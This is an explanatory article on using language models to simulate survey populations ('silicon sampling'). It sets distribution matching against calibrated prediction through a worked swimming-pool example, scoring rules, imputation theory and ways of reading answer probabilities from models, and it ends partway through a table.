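# Simulating Human Populations with Language Models: Matching the Spread of Answers or Predicting Each Answer

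## What is a model asked to do when it stands in for a population?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a survey question and a description of a person, it produces an answer for that person. Social scientists, pollsters and companies use this ability to replace some of the survey respondents, experiment participants and product users they would otherwise have to recruit. The most common form is *silicon sampling*, in which a language model answers a survey as each of many described people and the researcher treats the answers as a sample of respondents.

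Simulated answers can be judged by two quite different standards. Under *distribution matching*, the answers, taken together, should occur in the same proportions as a real population's answers. Under *calibrated prediction*, the model should give the best possible probability forecast for each answer, so that answers given a probability of 70% turn out to be true 70% of the time. Much of the disagreement about whether silicon sampling works comes from people applying different standards.

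### The procedure

A study of musical taste by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, follows the usual steps.

1. Choose a population. Researchers mostly start from an existing survey, because they then have human answers to compare with. Ma and colleagues took the 9,249 respondents to the 2012 round of a US government survey on participation in the arts.
2. Describe a person in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Here the description (often called a persona) gave the respondent's age, race, sex, ethnicity, education, income and type of neighborhood, and told the model that the year was 2012.
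3. Put the question. The model had to say yes or no to seventeen items of the form "Do you like to listen to jazz?"
4. Collect the answers and pool them. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. For each human respondent the researchers drew 30 sets of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 15 each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which came to 554,940 sets in all. The share of yes answers to the jazz question is then the simulated estimate of how many Americans liked jazz.

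Researchers can vary each step. The description can cover a whole group, or it can include a person's earlier survey answers or interview transcript. Instead of sampling answers, researchers can read off the probability the model assigns to each option, or ask it what percentage of the group would say yes.

### Where the idea came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced both the method and its name in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Argyle and colleagues thought that GPT-3 had absorbed many biases, each belonging to some kind of person, and that a suitable description of a person would bring out the matching bias, whereas critics had complained of bias as if each model had only one. They defined a model's "algorithmic fidelity" as the degree to which its patterns of ideas and attitudes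 mirror those in human subgroups. To have it, a model had to produce answers that readers could not tell from human ones and could use to guess the supposed writer's background. The answers also had to follow naturally from the description and show the same links between opinions, demographics and behavior as human data.

One obvious worry is that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of anybody. The paper's remedy was to take the descriptions from a representative survey. If V is a vote and B a personal background, the estimated vote is

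P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B,

where P(B), the mix of backgrounds, comes from the survey and P(V | B), the vote of a person with that background, comes from the model. This repairs the mix of people. It does nothing for a model that has a wrong idea of how a given kind of person votes.

The best-known test used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each respondent and recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name as the end of the sentence "In 2016, I voted for…". Averaged over the sample, the model gave the Republican 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the human respondents. The figures were 43.2% and 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ends. The researchers regarded these gaps as small, but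 the 2020 gap is not small for a pollster, because it shrinks a Democratic lead of nearly 18 points to under 6.

The researchers then turned each probability into a single vote, Republican if it was above one half, and compared it with the vote of the person the backstory was based on. The correlations ranged from 0.90 to 0.94. These high figures are less surprising given that the backstories included the respondent's party and ideology, and the match was poor for independents who leaned to neither party. Still, the founding paper already tested a model both on a group's totals and on matched individuals. For another test, the researchers wrote that they neither expected person-by-person agreement nor checked for it.

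Argyle and colleagues made the original claim of fidelity about GPT-3 and American politics. They asked others to find out how far it held elsewhere, and hundreds of papers have followed.

### Who uses simulated respondents

Much of the interest in using models this way comes from the cost of surveying people. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article carried by AM 920 The Answer, reports that fewer people answer surveys than used to and that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Argyle and colleagues paid $29 to run the model in one of their three studies.

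Academic researchers use silicon samples mainly to study opinion and the method itself. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies the method to pre-election polling for the November 2026 US midterms. Researchers also use silicon samples to try out experiments before paying human participants. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends this use by arguing that false positives are acceptable in a pilot study, because its purpose is to find possibilities that a study with people will then check.

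In July 2026 the startup Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion to build "agentic twins" of consumers, as Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. The pharmacy chain CVS Health had used 400,000 of them to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, and the consultancy Deloitte is also a client. The polling company YouGov (2026) markets digital twins to businesses too. Simile reports an accuracy of 85–99%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what was measured. A study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, which compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 human respondents in 57 surveys about personal-care products, needs similar care. As Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, those respondents had said how willing they would be to buy something, but nobody observed whether they bought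 it.

In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, the economist John Horton makes the more modest case that simulated customers can give a firm informal first impressions, which it then refines with more formal research. Some pollsters reject the method. The Pew Research Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion, according to Deane's *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026). Smith and colleagues (2026) did test the method there, in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, and judged that it did poorly.

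### Two standards and three targets

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) asks whether ordinary polls are measurements or forecasts. A measurement describes something that exists now, such as public opinion in a country, while a forecast predicts an outcome that someone can count later. Simulated respondents raise a similar question.

Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether they want a public swimming pool, and 60 say yes. A simulation matches the distribution of answers if 60 of its 100 simulated residents say yes, no matter which 60.

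Calibrated prediction requires a probability for each resident. A forecaster who knows nothing about them individually can give everyone a 60% chance of saying yes. That forecast is calibrated if 60% of residents do say yes, but it doesn't help identify them. If the forecaster learns which residents have children, they might instead give the 60 parents a 90% chance and the 40 others a 15% chance. If 54 of the parents and 6 of the others say yes, this forecast is calibrated too, and it predicts the same total of 60 yes answers. It is also *sharper*, meaning that its probabilities are further from the town's average.

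A *point prediction* gives only a best guess, without probabilities. If we know nothing about individual residents, the best guess for each one is yes. That guess will be right 60 times out of 100, but it describes a town in which everyone wants a pool, so the best prediction of each answer fails to match the spread of answers.

Besides a standard, a study has to choose what to reproduce. The simplest target is a group's *answer shares*, such as the 60% and 40% in the example. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes a project of this kind, in which the nonprofit CIP checks whether models capture the whole spread of opinion in a group, including minority views.

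A model can also be asked to predict one particular person's answer, which is harder. Researchers often call a simulation of this kind a digital twin, though companies and journalists also use the term for simulated groups. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models Taiwanese voters' demographic details and answers to 28 survey questions, then had them predict each voter's answers to 14 others. They object that most evaluations check only the group's totals, which doesn't show whether a model can predict any particular person's answers.

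The remaining target is a respondent's whole set of answers. Imagine that the town also asks about a higher local tax, and 50 of the 100 say yes. If 45 residents want both the pool and the tax, the two opinions are closely linked. A simulation could get both totals right and still have only 30 residents who want both, the number expected if the opinions were unrelated. Its *joint distribution*, the share of people who give each combination of answers, would then be wrong. Those combinations are needed to find out who supports what, or which opinions cluster. Ma and colleagues therefore checked the popularity of each of their seventeen musical genres and all 136 pairs of genres.

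### The measures

The table lists the usual measures, using the swimming pool example where possible. For the first four, 75% of the simulated town's answers are yes, compared with 60% of the real town's. The "flat" forecast gives everyone a 60% chance of saying yes, and the "sharp" forecast uses the information about children.

| Measure | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares, ignoring signs | (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15 |
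| Wasserstein distance | The portion of answers that must move to make the two sets of shares equal, times the steps each moves along the scale | With one step between no and yes: 0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How far each set of shares lies, in bits of information, from the average of the two; 0 means identical, 1 means no overlap | 0.019 |
| Spread ratio | Standard deviation of simulated answers divided by that of human answers | 0.43 / 0.49 = 0.88 |
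| Accuracy | Share of answers guessed exactly | "Yes" for everyone: 60% |
| Mean absolute error | Average number of scale steps between guess and answer | Guess 4, answer 2: error of 2 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers come true | 90% for 60 parents, 54 say yes: no gap. If 45 did: a gap of 15 points |
| Sharpness | Average departure of the forecasts from the population's share | Flat 0; sharp 0.36 |
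| Brier score | Average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no); lower is better | Flat 0.24; sharp 0.105 |
| Log score | Average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer; lower is better | Flat 0.67; sharp 0.36 |
| Ranked probability score | The squared gaps of the Brier score, summed over running totals of probability along an ordered scale; lower is better | See below |

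Two of these measures, the Wasserstein distance and the ranked probability score, are most useful when the options have an order, because they account for how far apart the options are. Suppose a simulation of a four-point scale puts 20% of the answers in the wrong place. Total variation is 0.2 whether the simulation moves those answers from "agree" to "strongly agree" or from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The ranked probability score applies to forecasts of a single answer. If a person answers "agree" on a scale of disagree, neutral and agree, a forecast with 60% on "agree" and 40% on "neutral" scores 0.16. With the 40% on "disagree" instead, it scores 0.32.

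The Jensen–Shannon figure can be hard to interpret at first, because an error of 15 percentage points comes out as 0.019. The formula is ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where P and Q are the two sets of shares and M is their average. Some studies report the square root of this figure, which would be 0.14 here, so readers have to check which version a paper uses before comparing numbers.

Accuracy means little without a baseline. In the survey that Ku and colleagues used, always naming the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy also differs in a more important way from the Brier, log and ranked probability scores, which are *proper scoring rules*. Under these rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. Suppose a forecaster believes that each resident has a 60% chance of saying yes but reports 100%. The expected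 Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, and the log score becomes infinite as soon as one resident says no, but the expected accuracy stays at 60%.

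## When do the two standards agree, and when do they conflict?

### A person drawn at random

In the town where 60 of 100 residents want a swimming pool, a resident picked at random has a 60% probability of saying yes, because 60 of the 100 possible picks would say yes. So for a forecaster who knows only which town the person lives in, the calibrated forecast and the town's answer shares are the same numbers. In general, P(Y = y | G = g) is both the share of group g that gives answer y and the probability that a randomly drawn member of g gives it.

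Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, asked models questions such as how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics. In the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, 15% of Andorrans were very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. Those four percentages are also the best possible forecast for a person described only as "someone from Andorra". Cao and colleagues therefore treat matching a country's shares as a form of calibration whose target is the whole spread of human answers, not just the most common one.

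Proper scoring rules lead to the same place. The Brier score comes in two versions, one that squares the gap for yes alone and one that adds up the squared gaps for every option. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, use the second, which runs from 0 to 2 and on a yes-or-no question is always double the first. All Brier figures from here on are of that kind. If the group's shares are p₁, p₂, … and the forecast is q₁, q₂, …, a person who gives answer j produces a loss of 1 + Σ q_k² − 2q_j. Averaging over the group and rearranging gives

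expected loss = Σ (q_k − p_k)² + (1 − Σ p_k²).

The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the shares. The second is the loss that remains because people in the group differ, and only more information about the individual can lower it. The log score splits in a similar way. A model trained to predict individual respondents under either rule therefore has its lowest expected loss when it forecasts the group's shares, even if the training data contain no percentages.

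The two standards also agree when the forecasts use better information, as long as the forecasts remain probabilities. For example, the separate forecasts for parents and for the other residents still predict 60 yes answers in total. Calibrated forecasts for all members of a group always average to the group's shares, so a researcher who wants only the total for one question can add up the individual probabilities and satisfy both standards.

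The probability a model gives an answer for "someone from Andorra" may not match the share of people in Andorra who give that answer. Wu and Xiao told a commercial model that the respondent was drawn at random from the survey's population, and found its probabilities close to the human shares on some questions and far off on others. They argue that a probability for one person's unknown answer and a frequency across people are different quantities, and that only a comparison with survey data can show that the two match.

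### One answer for each person

The two standards conflict when the simulation has to give each person a single answer. The table compares three ways to simulate a resident of the pool town when we know nothing else about them.

| Method | How often right | Simulated share of yes | Spread ratio | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 60% yes, 40% no | Names no single answer | 60% | Not applicable | 0.48 |
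| Always answer yes | 60% | 100% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Draw yes or no at random, 60 to 40 | 52% | 60% on average | 1 | 0.96 |

The forecast's loss of 0.48 is the irreducible term, 1 − 0.6² − 0.4². Always answering yes is the same as forecasting 100% yes, which is 0.4 too high for yes and 0.4 too low for no, so it adds 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 to the loss. The random draw is right when the draw and the resident's answer are both yes (0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases) or both no (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%). It is wrong in the other 48%, and each wrong answer has a loss of 2.

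Always answering yes scores better than the random draw on both accuracy and the Brier score applied to single answers. The only method that does well under both standards does not give a single answer.

How much the conflict matters depends on how divided the group is. If 95% of a town wanted the pool, always answering yes would be right 95% of the time, drawing answers at random in those proportions would be right 90.5% of the time, and neither would misdescribe the town badly. If everyone wanted it, all three methods would give the same answers. But the gap in accuracy doesn't reliably show how badly a method misdescribes a group. On the Andorran question, always naming the most common answer is right 29% of the time and drawing at random 26%, yet the first method describes every Andorran as "somewhat interested" in politics.

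### How much variety a profile can explain

Simulations normally start from some description of the person, so the next thing to work out is how far a description reduces the conflict. Let Y be a person's answer on a numerical scale and X the description. The point prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean answer of people who fit the description, E[Y|X]. Each actual answer is this prediction plus a remainder:

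Y = E[Y|X] + (Y − E[Y|X]).

Among people with the same description the remainder averages zero, whatever the description is, so it has no correlation with the prediction. The variances of two uncorrelated parts add up, and the variance of the remainder is the average variance among people who share a description. Hence

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)].

The total variety in answers is the variety between descriptions plus the average variety within them. In the pool town, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the total is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The difference between the predictions, 0.90 for parents and 0.15 for the others, accounts for 0.135 of this total, and the remaining 0.105 is the average variety within the two groups.

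The best point predictions vary only with what the description explains. If it explains a share R² of the variance in human answers, the predictions' spread ratio (their standard deviation divided by that of the human answers) is the square root of R². A description that explains 10% of the variance gives a ratio of about 0.32, one that explains 25% gives 0.50, and one that explains half gives only 0.71.

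Whether a low spread ratio is a problem therefore depends on what the answers are for. If they are meant as best guesses, a low ratio may be what a good predictor should produce, and a ratio near 1 would suggest a problem, because the predictions would vary more than the information behind them justifies. But a ratio of 0.32 is a serious defect when the answers are meant as a sample of respondents. The researcher can fix it by drawing each answer from the calibrated forecast for that person, which restores the missing within-group variation and brings the ratio up to 1.

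### What the right spread costs

The same problem arises in image restoration, such as when a program must recover a sharp picture from a blurred one. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) distinguishes two goals for such a program. One is low distortion, meaning that the result differs little from the original picture. The other is that the results, taken together, have the same statistics as natural images, so that nobody can tell them from real photographs. The first goal corresponds to predicting each person's answer and the second to matching the distribution of answers.

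They gave a small example that resembles a survey. A program has to guess a value that is −1, 0 or 1, but sees it only after random noise has been added. Suppose the values mean disagree, neutral and agree, and make up 40%, 20% and 40% of cases. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, neutral is never the most probable value, whatever the program sees. A program that always guesses the most probable value therefore never answers neutral, even though a fifth of the population is neutral. The guess with the least expected squared error almost always falls between two of the three values, so it isn't an answer anyone could give.

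In an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, Blau and Michaeli mixed in one blank picture for every ten digits and then added noise. As the noise grew, the most probable reconstruction was more often a blank, because digits come in thousands of shapes while all blanks look alike. A simulation that always gives the most probable answer has the same weakness. The less the profile reveals, the more often the simulation will give the group's most common answer.

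Blau and Michaeli proved that when the original is not fully recoverable and there is a unique best estimate, no measure of distortion reliably leads to the right distribution. A measure may do so in one case, but some arbitrarily small change in the problem will end the match. In the pool town, the best guess is yes for each of the 60 parents and no for each of the 40 others, which happens to give the correct total of 60. With 70 parents and 30 others at the same rates, the best guesses would include 70 yes answers, although only 67 or 68 residents would want the pool.

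They also found that a random draw from the calibrated forecast has the right distribution but exactly twice the smallest possible expected squared error. Given what the forecaster knows, the draw and the true answer are independent and have equal variance, so the variance of their difference is twice the variance of either. This is why the random draw in the pool town has an expected error of 0.96, while the forecast has an expected error of 0.48.

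Doubling the error is often more than necessary. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the cheapest way to reach any given degree of match. Let D* be the smallest possible squared error and P* the distance between the distribution of the best guesses and that of the true values (a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares the moves). If the simulation may miss the true distribution by a distance P no greater than P*, the least possible error is

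D(P) = D* + (P* − P)².

Removing half of the mismatch adds only a quarter as much error as removing all of it. When the forecaster knows nothing about individuals, P*² equals D*, so a perfect match requires double the error. When the forecaster knows who is a parent, D* is 0.21 and P*² is only 0.03, so a perfect match should be possible with an error of 0.24. Answering yes for every parent and no for everyone else achieves this, while random draws give an error of 0.42.

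Matching the distribution this way has a drawback that the formula misses because it compares only the overall distributions. In the real town, 6 parents don't want the pool and 6 people without children do. The simulated town has no such people, since every parent there wants the pool and no one else does. The correlation between having children and wanting the pool is 0.75 among the real residents and 1 among the simulated ones.

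The effect is larger with a weak profile. Suppose answers follow a bell curve with variance 1 and the profile explains 10% of that variance.

| Method | Mean squared error | Spread ratio | Variance of simulated answers that the profile explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the average for everyone | 1.00 | 0 | No variance to explain |
| Best prediction from the profile | 0.90 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Best prediction, stretched to the human spread | 1.37 | 1 | 100% |
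| Random draw from the forecast for that profile | 1.80 | 1 | 10%, as among people |

Of the methods that match the distribution here, stretching adds the least error, but it is still less accurate than ignoring the profile. It also makes everyone with the same profile give the same answer. The random draw has the largest errors in the table, but it is the only method with both the right spread and the right link between profile and answer. A researcher who wants to know how opinions differ between groups needs the random draw or the probabilities themselves.

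### Why statisticians don't fill gaps with the best guess

Survey statisticians faced this choice long before language models. Some people skip questions, so analysts who want a complete table of data fill in (or *impute*) the missing answers. The obvious method is to predict each one as accurately as possible.

In *Imputation is not prediction*, the statistician Stef van Buuren tested what happens when methods for filling in missing data are judged by accuracy. He removed known values from simulated data 1,000 times and filled the gaps in two ways, once with predictions from a regression and once with the same kind of prediction plus random noise. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.725 for the plain predictions and 1.025 for the noisy ones. As expected, the noise doubled the squared error. But although the plain predictions were more accurate, analysts who use data completed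 with them get biased estimates of how the variables relate to each other, with margins of error that are too narrow. Van Buuren warns that choosing imputation methods by accuracy could increase the rate of false positives.

The bias has the same cause as the correlation of 1 in the pool town. Best guesses fall exactly on the regression line, so the completed data make the relationship look tighter than it is.

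Donald Rubin developed the standard alternative, *multiple imputation*, which replaces each missing value with several possible ones. The differences among them reflect how uncertain the statistician is about the true value (Rubin, 1986, *Basic ideas of multiple imputation for nonresponse*). An analyst repeats the calculation on each completed copy of the data to see how much the result depends on the guesses.

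Rubin accepted less accurate entries because of how the data would be used. In *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, Rubin (1996) explains that the method was meant for public databases, where different people prepare and analyze the data. The preparers cannot know which averages, correlations or regressions the analysts will calculate, so they need entries that give valid results for all of them. A company that sells a panel of simulated consumers is in much the same position, since its clients will ask for breakdowns it didn't plan for.

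The comparison is limited because ordinary imputation uses answers from people who took the same survey to estimate how answers vary, while a silicon sample relies on the model for this. If the model's probabilities are wrong, random draws from them produce simulated answers that look realistically varied but misrepresent people's opinions.

### Calibrated but uninformative, matched but wrong

A simulation can meet either standard and still be of little use. For example, the flat forecast of 60% for every resident meets the standard of calibrated prediction.

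Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, define a calibrated forecaster as one that sorts cases into groups and reports the true average for each group. The groups need not be small, so the whole town can count as one group. The added error from grouping people who differ, known as *grouping loss*, appears only in a proper score. In the pool town, the Brier loss is 0.48 for the flat forecast and 0.21 for the one that separates parents from the rest. The difference of 0.27 is twice the variance between the two groups (0.135), because this version of the score counts yes and no separately.

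Sharpness alone is no better, since a forecast of 100% for everyone is as sharp as possible but wrong about 40 residents. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues combined the two requirements into a principle many forecasters now follow, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

A simulation can also match the distribution while getting most individual answers wrong. Suppose it assigns yes to all 40 residents without children and to 20 of the parents. The total is 60, which is exactly right, so a measure based only on the total can't detect any error. But only 6 of the 40 residents without children want the pool. Of the parents, about 18 of the 20 with a simulated yes want it, and about 4 of the 40 with a simulated no don't. So about 28 answers in 100 are correct, far fewer than the 52 that blind random draws would get.

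In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that giving a model more information about people can improve its results by one standard while worsening them by the other. They simulated answers about party preference, immigration and religion, plus reactions on Chinese social media to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. They gave three models more information about each person step by step, and measured how often the simulated answer matched the person's own and how far the simulated percentages for each answer were from the real ones. One measure improved while the other got worse in 26% of the 69 steps.

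On a question about the effect of immigration, a Qwen3 model's accuracy rose by about 9% relative to its earlier level when it received 25% of the available profile instead of 12.5%. But the share of simulated people who called the effect "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, further from the 31% of human respondents who had said so. The total variation distance between the simulated and human answers grew by about 11%. By contrast, in a case from the Luckin Coffee data, the model came closer to the real shares but predicted fewer individuals' answers correctly.

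These results fit the theory but don't test its central claim. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, which scores single answers and ignores probabilities, so they could not tell whether better-calibrated forecasts would have moved both measures in the same direction. In about three-quarters of the steps, the measures did not diverge. This is also expected, because the trade-off applies only once a simulation uses its information as well as possible. Until then, it can improve on both measures.

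### When the shares themselves are uncertain

So far the forecaster has known that 60% of the town wants the pool. Usually the share is uncertain, and the two standards then conflict again, even for a forecaster who reports only probabilities.

Suppose support in a town is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. The calibrated forecast for a single resident is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 50%. As a single estimate of the town's support, 50% also has the smallest expected squared error, but it is wrong by 20 points in either case.

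The error grows when such forecasts are combined to simulate a population. If 100 simulated residents each say yes with probability 50%, independently of one another, the number of yes answers will average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the council will build the pool only if at least 60 residents want it. The simulation gives this a chance of about 3%. The correct figure is about 49%, because the town with 70% support almost always passes the threshold and the town with 30% support almost never does. Simulating more people makes the error worse. With 10,000 residents, the simulated share will nearly always be within one point of 50%, which looks very precise even though the true level of support is near 30% or 70%.

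The remedy is to draw in two stages.

1. Draw the town's share, 30% or 70%, with equal chances.
2. Draw all the residents' answers using that share.
3. Repeat the whole procedure many times and look at how the totals vary from run to run.

Each resident still says yes in half of all runs, so the forecast for one person has not changed. But the totals now gather around 30 and 70, with a standard deviation of about 20. Although residents make up their minds independently, one resident's answer now helps predict another's for anyone who doesn't know the town's share of yes answers. If one resident says yes, the 70% town becomes more likely, and the probability that the next resident says yes rises from 50% to 58%.

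*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) studies this difference in machine learning, using the terms *joint* predictions (about several outcomes together) and *marginal* predictions (about one at a time). It gives the example of two forecasters and a coin. One believes that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. The other believes that it always lands the same way, with a two-thirds chance that this way is heads. Both give the next toss a one-third chance of tails, so no test on single tosses can tell them apart. But the first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second still gives it 1 in 3.

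Their other example resembles a market research problem. A service wants to recommend two of four films so that the customer enjoys at least one, and the customer is equally likely to be either of two types. The first film is practically certain to please one type and the second film the other, so each has a 50% chance of success. The remaining two films each have a 73% chance with one type and a 50% chance with the other, or 62% on average. The last two films are better individually, but the customer has a more than 10% chance of liking neither of them, and will almost certainly like one of the first two. A company that tests products one by one on simulated customers and chooses a range from the individual scores would make the wrong choice here.

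*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a drawing that might show a rabbit or a duck. A network that predicts how a random person would label it gives each animal 50%. Either people are split, or they all agree and the network has had too little data to learn which animal they see. Osband and colleagues separate the two cases by giving the network an extra random input, which stays fixed while the network predicts a set of labels and changes before the next set. If the predictions vary with this input, more data could reduce the uncertainty. The extra input corresponds to the town's share in the two-stage draw. Multiple imputation allows for the same uncertainty if the statistician draws new regression coefficients for each completed copy.

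They also proved that in some decision problems, a network can have a small expected log loss on single outcomes and still lead to choices no better than random guessing, whereas a small loss on joint outcomes always leads to nearly the best choice. The proof doesn't establish how often marginal predictions fail this way. If somebody only wants the best guess about the next respondent, the two-stage draw doesn't change that guess.

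The usual silicon sample omits the first stage. The researcher sends each description to the model separately, so the simulated answers share no uncertainty about the town as a whole. The margin of error calculated from such a sample accounts for random variation in sampling, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong about everyone at once.

### Stable opinions or chance

Even an exactly correct share of 60% also doesn't show whether each resident has a settled view. In one town of 100 people, 60 residents might always want the pool and 40 never want it. In another town of the same size, nobody might have a settled view, and each resident says yes with probability 60% whenever someone asks. A survey that asks each person once will find about 60 yes answers in both towns.

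Asking everyone a second time separates them:

| | First town: settled opinions | Second town: chance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes both times | 60% | 36% |
| No both times | 40% | 16% |
| Different answers | 0% | 48% |

The difference matters for both standards. In the first town, a model that is right 60% of the time could improve a lot, because a sufficiently detailed profile could predict every answer. In the second, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time, and the flat forecast is perfect, though it looked uninformative. With only one answer per person, a researcher cannot tell how much of the remaining error a better model could remove.

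Johnson and colleagues make the same point with coins. A calibrated forecast of 50% heads can mean that the coin is fair, or that it is one of two coins with opposite biases which the forecaster can't tell apart. Their solution is to train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see the first answer before it predicts the second. Seeing the first answer helps only if the model did not already have the true probabilities. They compare p(y), the probability the model gives answer y at first, with p(y|y), the probability it gives y after seeing that the first answer was y. The quantity

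p(y) × [p(y|y) − p(y)]

then equals the variance of the true probabilities around the forecast, provided that the model is calibrated on pairs.

The formula gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24 for the residents with settled opinions, which is the entire variance, and 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0 for those who answer by chance. It also applies to the uncertain town, where the pair is two residents instead of two answers from one. The result there is 0.5 × (0.58 − 0.5) = 0.04. Its square root is 0.2, so each of the two possible shares is 20 percentage points from 50%.

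Real surveys rarely meet the condition that the two answers be independent. People remember what they said last time, which makes them look more settled than they are, and some change their minds between interviews for good reasons. Asking a question twice is still more informative than asking it once. Without repeated answers from people, researchers have no human variation to compare with a simulation's variation from run to run. In Ma and colleagues' study of musical taste, the models answered many times for each respondent, but the respondents had answered only once, so the survey could not show how much the simulated sets of answers should differ.

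## Do a model's answer probabilities describe a population or its own uncertainty?

In the pool town, a 60% chance of a yes can describe either the share of residents who want a pool or a forecaster's uncertainty about one resident's answer. A language model's percentage may have neither meaning and only describe which words the model is likely to write next. Researchers can get percentages from a model in several ways, called *readouts*, and different readouts can give very different percentages for the same model and question.

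### Five readouts

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, it calculates a score for every token it could write and turns the scores into probabilities. If the prompt lists options A to D and stops where the answer should begin, a researcher can read off the *token probabilities* of the four letters and rescale them so that they add up to 1. With s for the score of an option, the result is

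p(y) = exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_k), summed over all options k.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) describes several problems with reading answer probabilities from a model's first token. The model may begin its reply with "My answer is B", so that the first token is "My" and the option letters get hardly any probability. If the options are names, several tokens can begin the same name ("Don", "donald" and "Tru" all lead to Donald Trump), and the researcher has to add up their probabilities. OpenAI's service also returns only the 20 most probable tokens.

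*Repeated sampling* means running the same prompt many times and counting the answers. If the model answers at once with a letter, the share of each answer approaches its token probability. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the shares can differ a lot from those probabilities. The share of runs that end in answer y is then an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might produce, Σ P(r) × P(y | r). Each text may make one answer nearly certain, even though different texts lead to different answers. The result also depends on the temperature, a number by which the program divides all scores before it turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At zero the model always writes the most probable token, so every run gives the same answer.

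A model can also produce many answers in one response, such as ABBBAABDDB. Each letter in this *written sequence* depends on the ones before it, so the model can make up for several Bs in a row by writing more As. It can't do this across separate runs.

For a *stated distribution*, the researcher asks the model to write a percentage for each option, for example "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". The model generates these figures as it does any other text, so they may reflect polls in its training data and may not match how often it would choose each option.

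*Decision models*, which companies have offered since autumn 2026, return a probability for each option and no text. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe AI, which has not published how it works. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, built an open equivalent from an ordinary language model. Their prompt ends with "The correct answer is (", and the program reads the token probabilities of the option labels. Extra training improves those probabilities, but the method of reading them is not new.

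| Readout | What the percentage could mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A share of people, the chance that an answer is right, or a preference for the letter A | Whether the percentages survive a change in the order or labels of the options |
| Repeated sampling | A share of people, or only the model's variation from run to run | Whether the runs vary as much as people do |
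| Written sequence | The shares in an imagined group of respondents | Whether the model can reproduce shares that the prompt gives it |
| Stated distribution | An estimate for a group or, if the prompt describes one person, a forecast for that person | Survey shares for a group; for individuals, how often the forecasts come true |
| Decision model | Confidence that an option is correct, or a share of people | Questions with known shares, as well as questions with known answers |

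### A coin with known odds

Most later comparisons of readouts build on *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024). Its first test used a biased coin rather than opinions. The prompt gave the coin's odds and told the model to simulate a toss. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from those odds, with too much weight on one side. The same models came much closer when they wrote a sequence of 30 tosses or stated the odds.

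For a coin, the share of tosses that land heads equals the confidence one should have that the next toss will land heads, so these token probabilities were wrong both as shares and as confidence levels. Probabilities close to 100% would suit a program that always names the most likely outcome, so they are more like a point prediction than a probabilistic forecast.

Meister and colleagues then asked models for the answers of human groups, such as Democrats, women or the inhabitants of a country, to 100 questions from US polls and 100 from international surveys. They also collected new data on how likely people were to read each of 235 books. Some prompts only named the group, and others also gave the group's real answer shares on five similar questions. The table gives the average total variation distance between the model's shares and the human ones.

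| Model | Token probabilities | The same, with adjusted temperature | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
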